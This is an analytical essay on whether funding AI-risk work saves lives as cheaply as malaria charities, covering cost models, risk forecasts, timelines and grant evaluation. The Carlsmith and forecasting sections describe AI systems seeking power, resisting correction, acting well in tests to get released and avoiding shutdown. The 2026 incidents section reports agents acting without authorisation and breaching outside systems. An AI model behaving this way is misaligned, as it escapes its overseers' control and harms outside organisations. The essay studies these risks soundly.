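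These two results seem inconsistent, since $1 billion divided by 330,000 is about $3,000. This is probably because Lewis averaged the *cost* over all his simulated cases, which gives a lot of weight to those in which the money achieves very little. Suppose a $1 billion programme is equally likely to save 100,000 years of life or 900,000. The cost per year is either $10,000 or $1,111, which averages about $5,600. But the programme saves 500,000 years in expectation, at $2,000 each. A donor who goes by expected value should divide the cost by the expected benefit, so $3,000 is probably the better summary of Lewis's model.

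Even that is expensive next to the best health programmes. Coefficient Giving recently lowered its standard for health grants so that it will fund anything that saves a year of healthy life for $100. By Lewis's figures, saving a year by preventing extinction costs 30 to 90 times as much. He concluded that preventing extinction was a worse buy than the best global health work but a better one than extra spending on health care in rich countries. He added that donors should be suspicious if it had turned out to be the best buy on a moral view that leaves out future generations, since that view greatly weakens the case for it. He was mainly arguing against people who assumed it was worthless unless one counted those generations.

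Lewis listed several weaknesses in his estimate. His choice of statistical distributions could change the answer by a factor of about two. People who think death is no loss to the person who dies would count fewer benefits. On the strictest version of the view, only people who exist now count, and the later the catastrophe comes, the more of them will have died of other causes. He thought extinction was probably less likely in the near future than later in the century, which made his estimate too generous.

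For AI, this last point could work the other way. If a donor thinks there is a 10 percent chance of extinction from AI within the next ten years, the risk is about 1 percent a year, a hundred times what Lewis assumed. If $1 billion still removes 1 percent of a year's risk, the cost falls to between $30 and $92 per year of life, which meets Coefficient Giving's standard. If the same 10 percent is spread over a century, the cost is $300 to $920, which is too high to meet the standard.

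Lewis thought his inputs were somewhat cautious compared with the beliefs of most effective altruists who focus on the far future. He also pointed out that someone who rejects them is disagreeing about the facts, not the moral value of future people, which seems right. In the example at the start of this comparison, $1 billion lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points, but on Lewis's inputs that takes $1 billion a year for a hundred years.

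### Shulman and Thornley's case for government spending

Governments already put a price on saving lives when they decide whether to build a safer road or regulate a pollutant. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, applied the same method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They wanted a case that didn't depend on future generations. The longtermist argument, they thought, would justify extreme sacrifices by people today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would never accept. (Shulman, who had criticised Karnofsky's bell curves in 2011, was by this time an adviser to Open Philanthropy, according to the working paper by Shulman and Thornley (2024).)

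They defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates, they put the chance of one from these three sources at 17 percent or more over the next century. They proposed a set of US government programmes that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and, they claimed, lower the risk in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

The benefit to Americans follows in a few steps. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the programmes lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. With 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. The US Department of Transportation values a life at $7 million to $16.5 million, based on how much people will pay or accept for small changes in their own risk of dying. At the lowest figure the lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and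 Thornley assumed that all the benefits arrive at the end of the decade and discounted them by 7 percent a year, which leaves

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

That is well over $400 billion. They calculate that about 80 percent of the benefit would go to Americans already alive, so the programmes would be worth their cost even without counting the benefit to the next generation.

Shulman and Thornley thought 0.5 percentage points was a better estimate of the cut in risk, and 0.1 a safe minimum. With the higher estimate, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. The margin is much thinner on another common test, which puts a value on each year of healthy life. At $100,000 a year and a cut of 0.1 points, the benefit is about $412 billion. At $50,000 a year, a threshold that US health researchers often cite, the benefit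 would be half that, and the package as a whole would cost more than its benefits are worth. Shulman and Thornley consider that threshold out of date.

They defend the 0.1-point figure with a thought experiment. They ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that match ours in everything we know and differ in everything we don't. They claim that the programmes would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of these worlds. This restates the claim in a form that is easier to picture, but adds no evidence for it.

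Their case is stronger for pandemics than for AI, because people have observed how often pandemics happen and have no comparable record for AI catastrophes. One estimate put the total cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad seem to come about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of one from 1 percent to 0.8 percent is therefore worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic programmes would cost.

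A donor also learns very little about how AI compares with malaria from whether AI spending passes a government's test, because the US government will pay $7 million to save an American life, about 1,500 times what GiveWell's charities spend to save a child. A fairer comparison counts lives saved worldwide. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves at least five million lives, so if that takes $400 billion, each life costs no more than $80,000. If the same money cuts the risk by 0.5 points, each life costs no more than $16,000.

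The table compares these figures with the others, counting only people alive now. It uses today's population for Lewis's figures and for Greaves and MacAskill's.

| Assumptions | Cut in risk per $1 billion (percentage points) | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis, central inputs | 0.0001 | $122,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, minimum | 0.00025 | $80,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, best estimate | 0.00125 | $16,000 |
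| Greaves and MacAskill on AI | 0.001 | $12,200 |
| Break-even with GiveWell's average | 0.0027 | $4,500 |
| Illustration at the start | 0.01 | $1,220 |

Counting only people alive today, none of the published assumptions makes AI safety save lives as cheaply as GiveWell's charities do. Greaves and MacAskill's figures make it nearly three times as expensive, although with 10²⁴ future people the same figures imply a trillion lives saved for $100. All these writers deliberately chose cautious inputs, however, and only Greaves and MacAskill's apply to AI alone.

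Most of the money in Shulman and Thornley's package is not for AI. The package includes about $176 billion for biodefence and $122 billion for a network that would look for new pathogens in wastewater, but only up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. To match GiveWell's average, that $10 billion would have to save about 2.2 million lives, which means lowering the risk by 0.044 percentage points. That is nearly half of the smallest reduction they claim for the whole package, but only 9 percent of their best estimate. If one accepts the best estimate, AI work could plausibly account for that much of it.

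### Descendants on both sides

Counting only people alive today avoids the dispute over future generations, but it also leaves out part of the case for nets. A child who survives malaria may grow up to have children and grandchildren.

In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) used standard population models to challenge the idea that donors who care equally about present and future people should put preventing extinction first. According to the summary in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, they class both bed nets and extinction prevention as "population-affecting interventions" because both do good mainly by changing how many people, or years of life, there are. Policies that change how many children people want belong to the same group.

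Suppose, for example, that each person is replaced by one descendant in every generation. Saving one child then adds one person to each later generation, and preventing extinction adds 8.2 billion. Over ten generations, both benefits grow by the same factor. The comparison is therefore the same as it was for people alive today, and a large future doesn't favour work on AI risk over saving children.

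The multipliers differ if the size of the population depends on something other than how many people there were before. For instance, if a shortage of land or jobs limits how many children people have, one extra survivor may mean slightly fewer births elsewhere, and after a few generations the population may be the same size as it would have been without that survivor. Extinction is permanent with or without such limits. So a longtermist has to argue both that the future is large and that saving a child has little lasting effect on the population.

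### Modelling an AI charity

A figure for what $1 billion would achieve doesn't help a donor choose between two charities. For that, someone has to connect a charity's budget to the risk, as GiveWell connects a dose of medicine to a death. One simple way is to estimate the value of an extra researcher:

lives saved = chance of extinction × share of it that doubling the research would prevent ÷ number of researchers × number of people

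Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the chance of extinction from AI is 5 percent, that doubling the amount of research would prevent 2 percent of those catastrophes, and that 2,000 people work on the problem. One more researcher then saves

0.05 × 0.02 ÷ 2,000 × 8.2 billion = 4,100 lives

in expectation. If a charity can train and pay that person for a career at a cost of $2 million, each life costs about $490. If doubling the research would prevent only 0.1 percent of the catastrophes, each life costs about $9,800. GiveWell's figure lies between the two, and the whole difference comes from the one input for which nobody has data.

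A modeller can avoid that input by estimating only how much useful research a programme brings about per dollar. This is a sensible way to compare a workshop for students with a grant to a professor, since both lead to more research, but a donor can't use it to judge whether either is better than malaria nets.

The Oxford Prioritisation Project was a group of volunteers who spent the first five months of 2017 deciding how to give away £10,000. *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review*, by Sittler and Jacob L, the project's director and secretary, reports that four of the nine members dropped out. The group had planned to draw up a shortlist of charities in a principled way, but the two leaders ended up picking four themselves, based partly on hunches about impact and partly on which charities would be interesting to model. MIRI was one of the four. The team built a quantitative model of each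 charity in the last few weeks and gave the money to 80,000 Hours, the careers nonprofit.

Sittler and Jacob L considered the models the project's most useful product, but also "extremely speculative". Sittler estimated that he had spent about 500 focused hours and 200 less focused ones on the project, and Jacob L spent about 100. At £15 an hour, their time was worth £12,000, more than the grant. A small donor can't sensibly do this much work for every gift, which is one reason GiveWell exists.

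Dickens (2016), in *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection*, had built a model for comparing causes that discounted rough estimates, much as Karnofsky had proposed in 2011. Unlike Karnofsky, he concluded that quantitative models were the best way to choose between causes, as long as they applied this discount. Setting the discount requires a number for how unreliable each estimate is, and for AI, modelers have to guess that number.

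Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, released a more elaborate tool in 2023. It compares work on global health, farmed animals and existential risk in a common unit, the years of healthy human life gained per $1,000. The health figures come from GiveWell and others, with some uncertainty added. For existential risk, the user enters a range for each input, such as the yearly risk in different eras and how much a project changes it. The program then draws 150,000 combinations from those ranges and simulates the outcome of each.

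In many of these simulated futures the project makes no difference, because humanity survives without it or dies out in spite of it. In some the project prevents extinction, and in others it causes an extinction that wouldn't otherwise have happened. The default settings give AI projects a real chance of backfiring this way. The effect on risk lasts only a few decades. By default the program also stops counting after 1,000 years and assumes that people stay on Earth, but users can change both settings.

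Once they do, the results depend most on how long humanity lasts and how fast it spreads through space. With settings the team found plausible, work on existential risk came out far ahead in the long run. But the average kept switching between positive and negative from one batch of 150,000 simulations to the next, and stabilized only after billions of simulations.

Suppose, for example, that a project has a one in ten million chance of leading to a future with an extra trillion years of life, and otherwise does nothing. The project will almost certainly have no effect, but its expected value is 100,000 years. A batch of 150,000 simulations will miss the good outcome about 98.5 percent of the time and give an estimate of zero. If the good outcome comes up once, the estimate will be nearly seven million years. Neither estimate is close to the true expected value.

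Rethink Priorities' team warned that the tool was inadequate for definitive comparisons between causes. For instance, they had treated all the inputs as independent. If projects were most likely to backfire in futures where humanity spreads fastest, the expected value of work on existential risk could be massively negative. They knew of no strong reason to expect that correlation, but an overlooked correlation could reverse the result.

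GiveWell's models have some of the same weaknesses. Its staff also multiply uncertain inputs, make philosophical judgements about how to weigh a death against extra income, and try to allow for other funders. But they can check important parts of the calculation against real-world data. They know roughly how many children died before a programme started and what happened in trials of the medicine. They have also begun to review grants two or three years after making them, to see how well the grants met expectations. Someone modelling an AI charity could likewise check whether it hired the researchers and whether they published anything useful, but would still have to judge how much the research lowered the risk.

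### Evaluators who don't estimate a cost per life

Some advisers who recommend AI projects don't advertise them with an estimate of lives saved per dollar. One example is Longview, which advises donors and runs the Emerging Challenges Fund, which is open to the public. Its staff investigate how much a project would reduce global catastrophic risks. In 2025 the fund raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, an average of about $690 each, and made six grants. Some grants supported policy work, including discussions between the United States and China on AI and arms control. Others paid for research, such as tests of what AI systems can do and whether they could help someone misuse biology.

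They offer expertise and speed instead. Longview had six specialists in AI grants going into 2026, and says it can respond to urgent opportunities within days. Its donors don't have to study each organisation's budget and track record, or work out whether someone else would have funded it. GiveWell's staff look into the same questions, and GiveWell (2017) gives an organisation's track record significant weight because cost-effectiveness estimates have so many limitations. So the two methods have much in common, even though only one produces a headline number.

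GiveWell and Longview differ more in what outsiders can check. GiveWell publishes its spreadsheets, so a reader who thinks the medicine prevents 30 percent of deaths rather than 46 percent can change the number and see how the estimate changes. Longview describes the grants from its public fund in an annual report, but it also runs private funds for people who give more than $100,000, and it sends reports on those only to the donors. Longview says the private funds let it support riskier or confidential projects. Some work on AI policy probably does need confidentiality, but that also prevents critics from examining it.

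Disagreements are also harder to settle without a common unit. When Longview described its work on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter endorsed its private fund for frontier AI but felt "only barely positive" about another, which supports research on whether AI systems could have experiences. The commenter expected that fund to pay for unfocused work that would do little for the long-term future. The fund's manager replied that he had the same long-term goal and thought broad research and field-building were among the best ways to reach it. Both positions are reasonable, and neither person had an estimate that could have persuaded the other. When GiveWell's staff disagree about nets or vitamin A, they can usually trace the disagreement to a particular input and look for better data on it.

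Most donors can't judge between specialists, so Giving What We Can evaluates charity evaluators for them. It explains in *Malaria Consortium* that it doesn't assess individual charities, and relies on evaluators whose research it has looked into. It concluded that GiveWell's recommendations were well suited to donors who want to do as much good as possible in global health. Such a check can show whether an evaluator asks sensible questions, follows its own method and is honest about uncertainty. This is useful for AI funds too, perhaps more so, since their donors have to take more on trust. But an evaluator of AI projects can pass every such test and still not know whether $1 billion lowers the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points or by 0.0001.

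## How likely an AI catastrophe is

How much $1 billion can do about AI risk depends partly on how large the risk is. Some forecasters who have studied the question give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 100.

For some time the best-known estimate was Toby Ord's. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century at one in ten, which made up most of the one in six he gave for all causes combined. Ord judged the risk as a whole, so readers who disagreed had no individual step to dispute.

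### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) described how AI could cause a catastrophe. He considered AI systems that can make plans, understand how people gain and keep power, and outdo the best humans at work such as science or political strategy. Such a system may try to get money, computers and influence because they help with almost any goal. If its goal is a bad one, it also has a reason to stop people from correcting it.

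To show why anyone would use a system like that, he imagined scientists breeding chimpanzees much cleverer than humans. The chimps design vaccines and win elections in return for food and entertainment, but they don't care about people. Even if everyone knew the danger, someone trying to stop a pandemic or beat a rival would be tempted to use them.

Carlsmith gave each step a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones had happened, then multiplied:

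0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

In "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?", Joe Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities for six steps leading to catastrophe and got about a 5 percent chance of one by 2070. In May 2022 he added a note raising the estimate to more than 10 percent, but did not give new figures for the separate steps.

Open Philanthropy later paid for a review by superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events over a year or two. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports their median answers as of May 2023. The running totals below come from multiplying down each column.

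| By 2070 | Carlsmith (2021) | Running total | Superforecasters | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
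| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps, but less worried about what happens once unsafe systems are available. He gave the last three steps together a chance of about one in four, while their medians imply one in 200. Part of that gap is moral, because the last step involves judging how bad it would be for machines to replace humans in charge of the future.

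Carlsmith moved only a little towards the superforecasters' view, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and he didn't know how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future.

### How a chain can mislead

When asked directly, the same superforecasters put the chance of the whole scenario at 1 percent, five times what their separate answers imply when multiplied together. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since the product of the medians for each part need not equal the median for the whole, but it shows how much the method can affect the estimate.

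Multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to produce a low number. Six steps at 90 percent each give 53 percent, at 80 percent they give 26, and at 60 percent they give less than 5. People who are reluctant to call anything nearly certain will therefore get a lower answer whenever someone splits a step in two. When they estimate later steps, they may also fail to fully account for the earlier ones having happened. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each of two failures has a 90 percent chance if it is hard and a 10 percent chance if it is easy. Each failure has a 50 percent chance overall, so a careless forecaster multiplies and gets a 25 percent chance of both. The right answer is 41 percent, because the first failure is a strong sign that alignment is hard.

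Nate Soares of MIRI, who reviewed the report, put the risk at over 77 percent. He thought humanity needed many things to go right, so the report's chain of conditions should be the conditions for survival. Eli Lifland similarly objected in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the report treated the task as avoiding a catastrophe by 2070, when people need to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely.

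Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps can also make a story look too likely. Someone who can't picture a step clearly may guess about 50 percent, and six such guesses multiply to 1.6 percent, even if the story's true probability is one in a million. This was Karnofsky's objection to Hanson's ten propositions about freezing the dead. Carlsmith had some of the same doubt about his own report, which described "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future were generally wrong. He also pointed out that most of the people he discussed AI with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

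His answer ranged from about 1 to 40 percent when he tried low and high figures for each step, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. The report is much more useful for finding where people disagree than for deciding whether the risk is 5 percent or 2.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a more systematic comparison of opinions. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about AI, nuclear war and disease, discussed them in teams, and could win money for persuading others. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving.

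The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 percent. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 1 percent for superforecasters and 6 percent for experts in various fields. Hardly anyone in either group changed their mind, although they had months to discuss the evidence.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found this hard to reconcile with the idea that participants were carefully weighing evidence. They suggested that people look for support for what they already believe, especially when nobody could prove them wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

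Some participants gave more mundane explanations. One wrote that he often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the subject by then, and that he never felt any connection with his dozen mostly anonymous teammates. Another said his group hardly argued. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. So the tournament is fairly weak evidence that better discussion wouldn't help.

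It is also hard to say which group deserves more trust. About 42 percent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, so the experts were not a typical sample of their fields. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to score the forecasts, so they rewarded people for predicting what others would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. But superforecasters are a small group who often talk to each other, so they may have predicted well simply because they knew each other's views.

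Disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive explains only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent. The AI experts' median rose from 2 to 6 percent, which was still six times the superforecasters' figure.

When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 between existential risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI. A superforecaster who put the risk from AI below 1 percent could still think that reducing it got too little money. Malaria wasn't an option, so the answers don't show that either group would have chosen AI over it.

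### A closer look at the disagreement

The institute then ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Neither group changed their estimates much, and by the end the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent among the worried and 0.12 percent among the sceptics.

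They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap, so several more years of evidence may not settle the argument.

The two sides were much closer about the very long run. The sceptics put the chance that AI would lead to extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the worried group put it at 40 percent. Many of the sceptics apparently expected change to come slowly enough for people to respond, but didn't assume that everything would turn out well.

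### What researchers say in surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed a much larger group. Its *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, though the 2024 results were not yet out when Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote it. For the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals.

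Survey respondents estimated the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" in answer to several versions of the question. One version covered any future advances in AI, and another covered humans being unable to control them. According to DailyAI, the median was 5 percent or more in every version, and between about a third and a half of those who answered gave more than 10 percent. The estimates include outcomes in which people permanently lose control but survive.

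About 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. Researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond, but so may those who are irritated by such worries. Expertise in machine learning also doesn't make someone good at predicting wars, laws or the behaviour of companies.

The answers depended heavily on wording. Researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same odds for 2116. The two answers are hard to reconcile, since an occupation is a collection of tasks. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one in the previous year's survey.

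Estimates of small probabilities are even more sensitive to how the question is worded. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely extinction was, those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5 percent. Those who answered in odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, gave a median of one in 15 million. A staff member thought the tournament's participants were less easily swayed, but the institute hadn't tested the same change of wording on them.

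### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, conducted from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. That would be more than 800 million people today, but far short of extinction.

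The experts considered two possible futures for AI in 2030. In one, it is no more than a capable assistant. In the other, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert thought AI would account for about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century if AI progress is rapid, and about 30 percent if it is slow. A donor who uses these figures therefore also has to estimate how likely rapid progress is.

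The superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70 percent chance, compared with the experts' 62 percent, that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. This fits the superforecasters' answers to Carlsmith's six steps, where they expected many problems but doubted that these would lead to a loss of control. Forecasters in the panel who thought a catastrophe unlikely often argued that smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one happened.

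People who work on existential risk give much higher figures. In February 2026, the median estimate among 59 attendees at a meeting for leaders in the field was a 25 percent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. They know the arguments well, but many chose their careers because they found those arguments convincing.

### How the expected date moved closer

In 2016 Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036. Four years later his colleague Ajeya Cotra built a model for Open Philanthropy that produced a range of dates. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. Then she projected how quickly computers would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and developers' spending would grow, to estimate when someone could afford it.

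Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the training run needs a million times as much effective computation as the biggest budget now buys, and that those three trends together multiply what developers can buy by ten every two years. Developers could then afford the run in 12 years. If the requirement were 1,000 times higher, they could afford it in 18. A thousandfold error about the brain would therefore shift the date by only six years, but the date also depends on the trends continuing.

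Cotra's median was about 2050. One reader who replaced her inputs with his own got about 2030 from the same spreadsheet, so the result depended heavily on judgement. In 2022 she moved her median to around 2040. Open Philanthropy included both pieces in a 2024 list of its staff's writings, and stressed that it had no institutional view on AI and that its staff often disagreed.

Other forecasters now expect major changes much sooner. The AI Futures Project, whose members include Lifland and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, predicts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. This milestone could come well before transformative AI, so these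 figures don't mean that the forecast for transformative AI has moved from 2040 to 2028.

Forecasters who expected AI to improve quickly have been closer to the measured results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers were known by mid-2025. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent and the experts 24.6 percent.

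AI systems continued to improve in 2026. METR, a research organisation that tests them, measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete half the time, where length is how long the task would take a skilled person. That length was about three and a half hours for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and at least 16 hours for an Anthropic model tested in March 2026. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring lengths above 16 hours.

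This makes very late dates for powerful AI harder to defend, and it gives anyone who relied on those dates as a reason not to worry cause to raise their estimate of the risk. It doesn't show that the worried group was right about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, partly because both had been too optimistic about green technology, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risk. A forecaster can also consider rapid AI progress much more likely than catastrophe. In her forecasts for 2026, Cotra put the chance of nearly complete automation of AI research at 10 percent and the chance of an unrecoverable loss of control at 0.5 percent.

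### The case for a low estimate

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford who wanted more work on AI safety, re-examined the classic arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky in talks and interviews from 2018 onwards. He thought they relied too much on a sudden jump, in which an AI becomes overwhelmingly capable before anyone has learned to give it good goals. If progress is gradual, he argued, developers will see weaker systems fail first. They also can't sell a cleaning robot that damages the house, so they have to improve its goals and its abilities together.

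Garfinkel also distrusted the step from "most possible goals would be dangerous" to "the AI that people build will probably be dangerous". Most ways of assembling aircraft parts would produce something that crashes, but engineers don't choose designs at random.

Thorstad, the critic of longtermist arithmetic, has attacked the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI will improve itself faster and faster until it far surpasses humans. The dispute is easier to follow with a simple sum. Suppose the first improvement is worth g, and each improvement makes possible another that is r times as large. If r is below 1, the total is

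g + gr + gr² + … = g/(1 − r)

With g at 10 points and r at 0.8, the total never passes 50, but if r is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find and that one slow part of the process, such as running experiments, can hold up the rest. He also points out that computing power has grown exponentially for decades while many of the abilities that depend on it have improved far more slowly. He concludes that supporters of the hypothesis haven't given nearly enough evidence for such an extraordinary claim.

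These criticisms weaken Bostrom's account more than Carlsmith's. Carlsmith relied less on a sudden jump or on self-improvement, and he expected developers to fix faults they could see. He worried about systems that behave well in tests, either because the tests miss something or because a system has learned that good behaviour will get it released. Garfinkel's example of a cleaning robot is reassuring only if the robot's faults show up before anyone depends on it.

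The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued more recently that AI is a "normal technology". They expect businesses and governments to adopt it slowly, just as factories took decades to reorganise around electricity, leaving time to set limits on what AI may control. They also object to putting probabilities on human extinction by AI, because forecasters have neither past cases to count, as insurers do for car accidents, nor a tested theory like the one astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path.

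Several teams in the 2022 tournament argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult. Two million people live in the Sahara, and others live in remote forests and on small islands. A power-seeking AI would have little reason to hunt them down. This is a good reason to estimate a lower probability for extinction than for losing control of AI. The difference matters a lot to a donor who counts deaths among people now alive, but less to a longtermist, who might consider a future with only a few thousand powerless survivors nearly as great a loss as extinction.

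The sceptics have a strong case against anyone who claims to *know* that the risk is high. Their case for a particular low number is weaker, because nobody can derive 0.1 percent from past cases either. Rapid progress since 2022 has also weakened the argument that there will be plenty of time, although Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that AI's abilities in tests matter less than how much control people give it.

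### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from more than one leading company took actions no one had authorised, and in some cases broke into outside organisations' computer systems. Several of the incidents happened during tests of the agents' hacking skills, when they were supposed to stay within set limits.

The incidents are evidence for some of the steps in Carlsmith's argument. Companies built capable agents before they could reliably control them, and the safeguards failed at firms that take safety more seriously than most.

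However, the damage was tiny compared with Carlsmith's threshold of $1 trillion, and people found out what had happened and intervened. An agent that breaks rules to do well in a test does not necessarily seek lasting power. The companies also paused some of their work and tightened controls, the kind of response the more optimistic forecasters had predicted. It is too early to tell whether that response will be enough for more capable systems.

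The more surprising the incidents were, the more they should change someone's estimate. Suppose incidents like these had a 90 percent chance of happening in a world heading for catastrophe and a 60 percent chance otherwise. Anyone who learned of them should then multiply their estimated odds of catastrophe by 1.5. A person who started at 10 percent should move to about 14 percent, and one who started at 1 percent to about 1.5 percent. Someone who had thought such behaviour almost impossible in a safe world should move much further. The 2026 panel answered in May and June, before the companies disclosed the most serious incidents, so its figures don't take those incidents into account.

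## Whether donations reduce the risk or add to it

A donor can estimate the risk from AI and still not know whether grants reduce it. Funders of bed nets can check whether fewer children die in the villages that got them, but if no AI catastrophe happens, funders can't tell whether their grants prevented one or the danger was never real. They therefore rely on indirect signs, such as good research, its use by developers and growth in the number of people in the field. All of these can appear while the risk stays the same or rises.

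In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky said that anyone who feels confident of improving the long-run future is wrong. Alignment research might draw people away from a method that would have worked to one that fails. It might also make developers feel safer than they are, or help a would-be dictator build an AI that obeys him perfectly. He put the odds that a given project helps in the very long run at slightly worse than 51 to 49. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought 60 to 40 was realistic for some technical work over the next few decades, though he expected most projects to make no difference.

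Such odds greatly raise the cost of saving a life. If a project does as much harm when it backfires as good when it works, odds of 60 to 40 in its favor leave only a fifth of the expected benefit. The hypothetical AI work that saved a life for $1,220 would then cost $6,100 per life, more than GiveWell's average. At 51 to 49, it would cost $61,000.

Wiblin objected that doubling all the safety work would surely be better than a coin flip. Karnofsky agreed, because errors average out over many projects. If 1,000 independent projects of equal size each have a 51 percent chance of helping, there is about a 73 percent chance that more of them help than harm. With 10,000 projects, the chance is about 98 percent. Funding more projects therefore makes net harm less likely, but it doesn't raise the expected benefit per dollar. Errors also average out only if the projects fail for different reasons,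 and people who share a funder and a worldview will tend to make the same mistakes.

### MIRI and the unimpressed reviewers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy granted $500,000 to MIRI, the charity Karnofsky had turned down four years earlier, and MIRI (2016) called the grant its largest ever. Open Philanthropy had never found a good way to judge MIRI's research, so its staff set up an unusually thorough review. MIRI chose five recent results, and four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei) and eight outside academics reviewed parts of the work. Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme.

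Most of the results concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of how a computer should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't had time to prove. For example, a program that hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of pi might reasonably give a one in ten chance that the digit is 7.

The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The clear exception was one paper that its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Together, the five results seemed comparable to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers.

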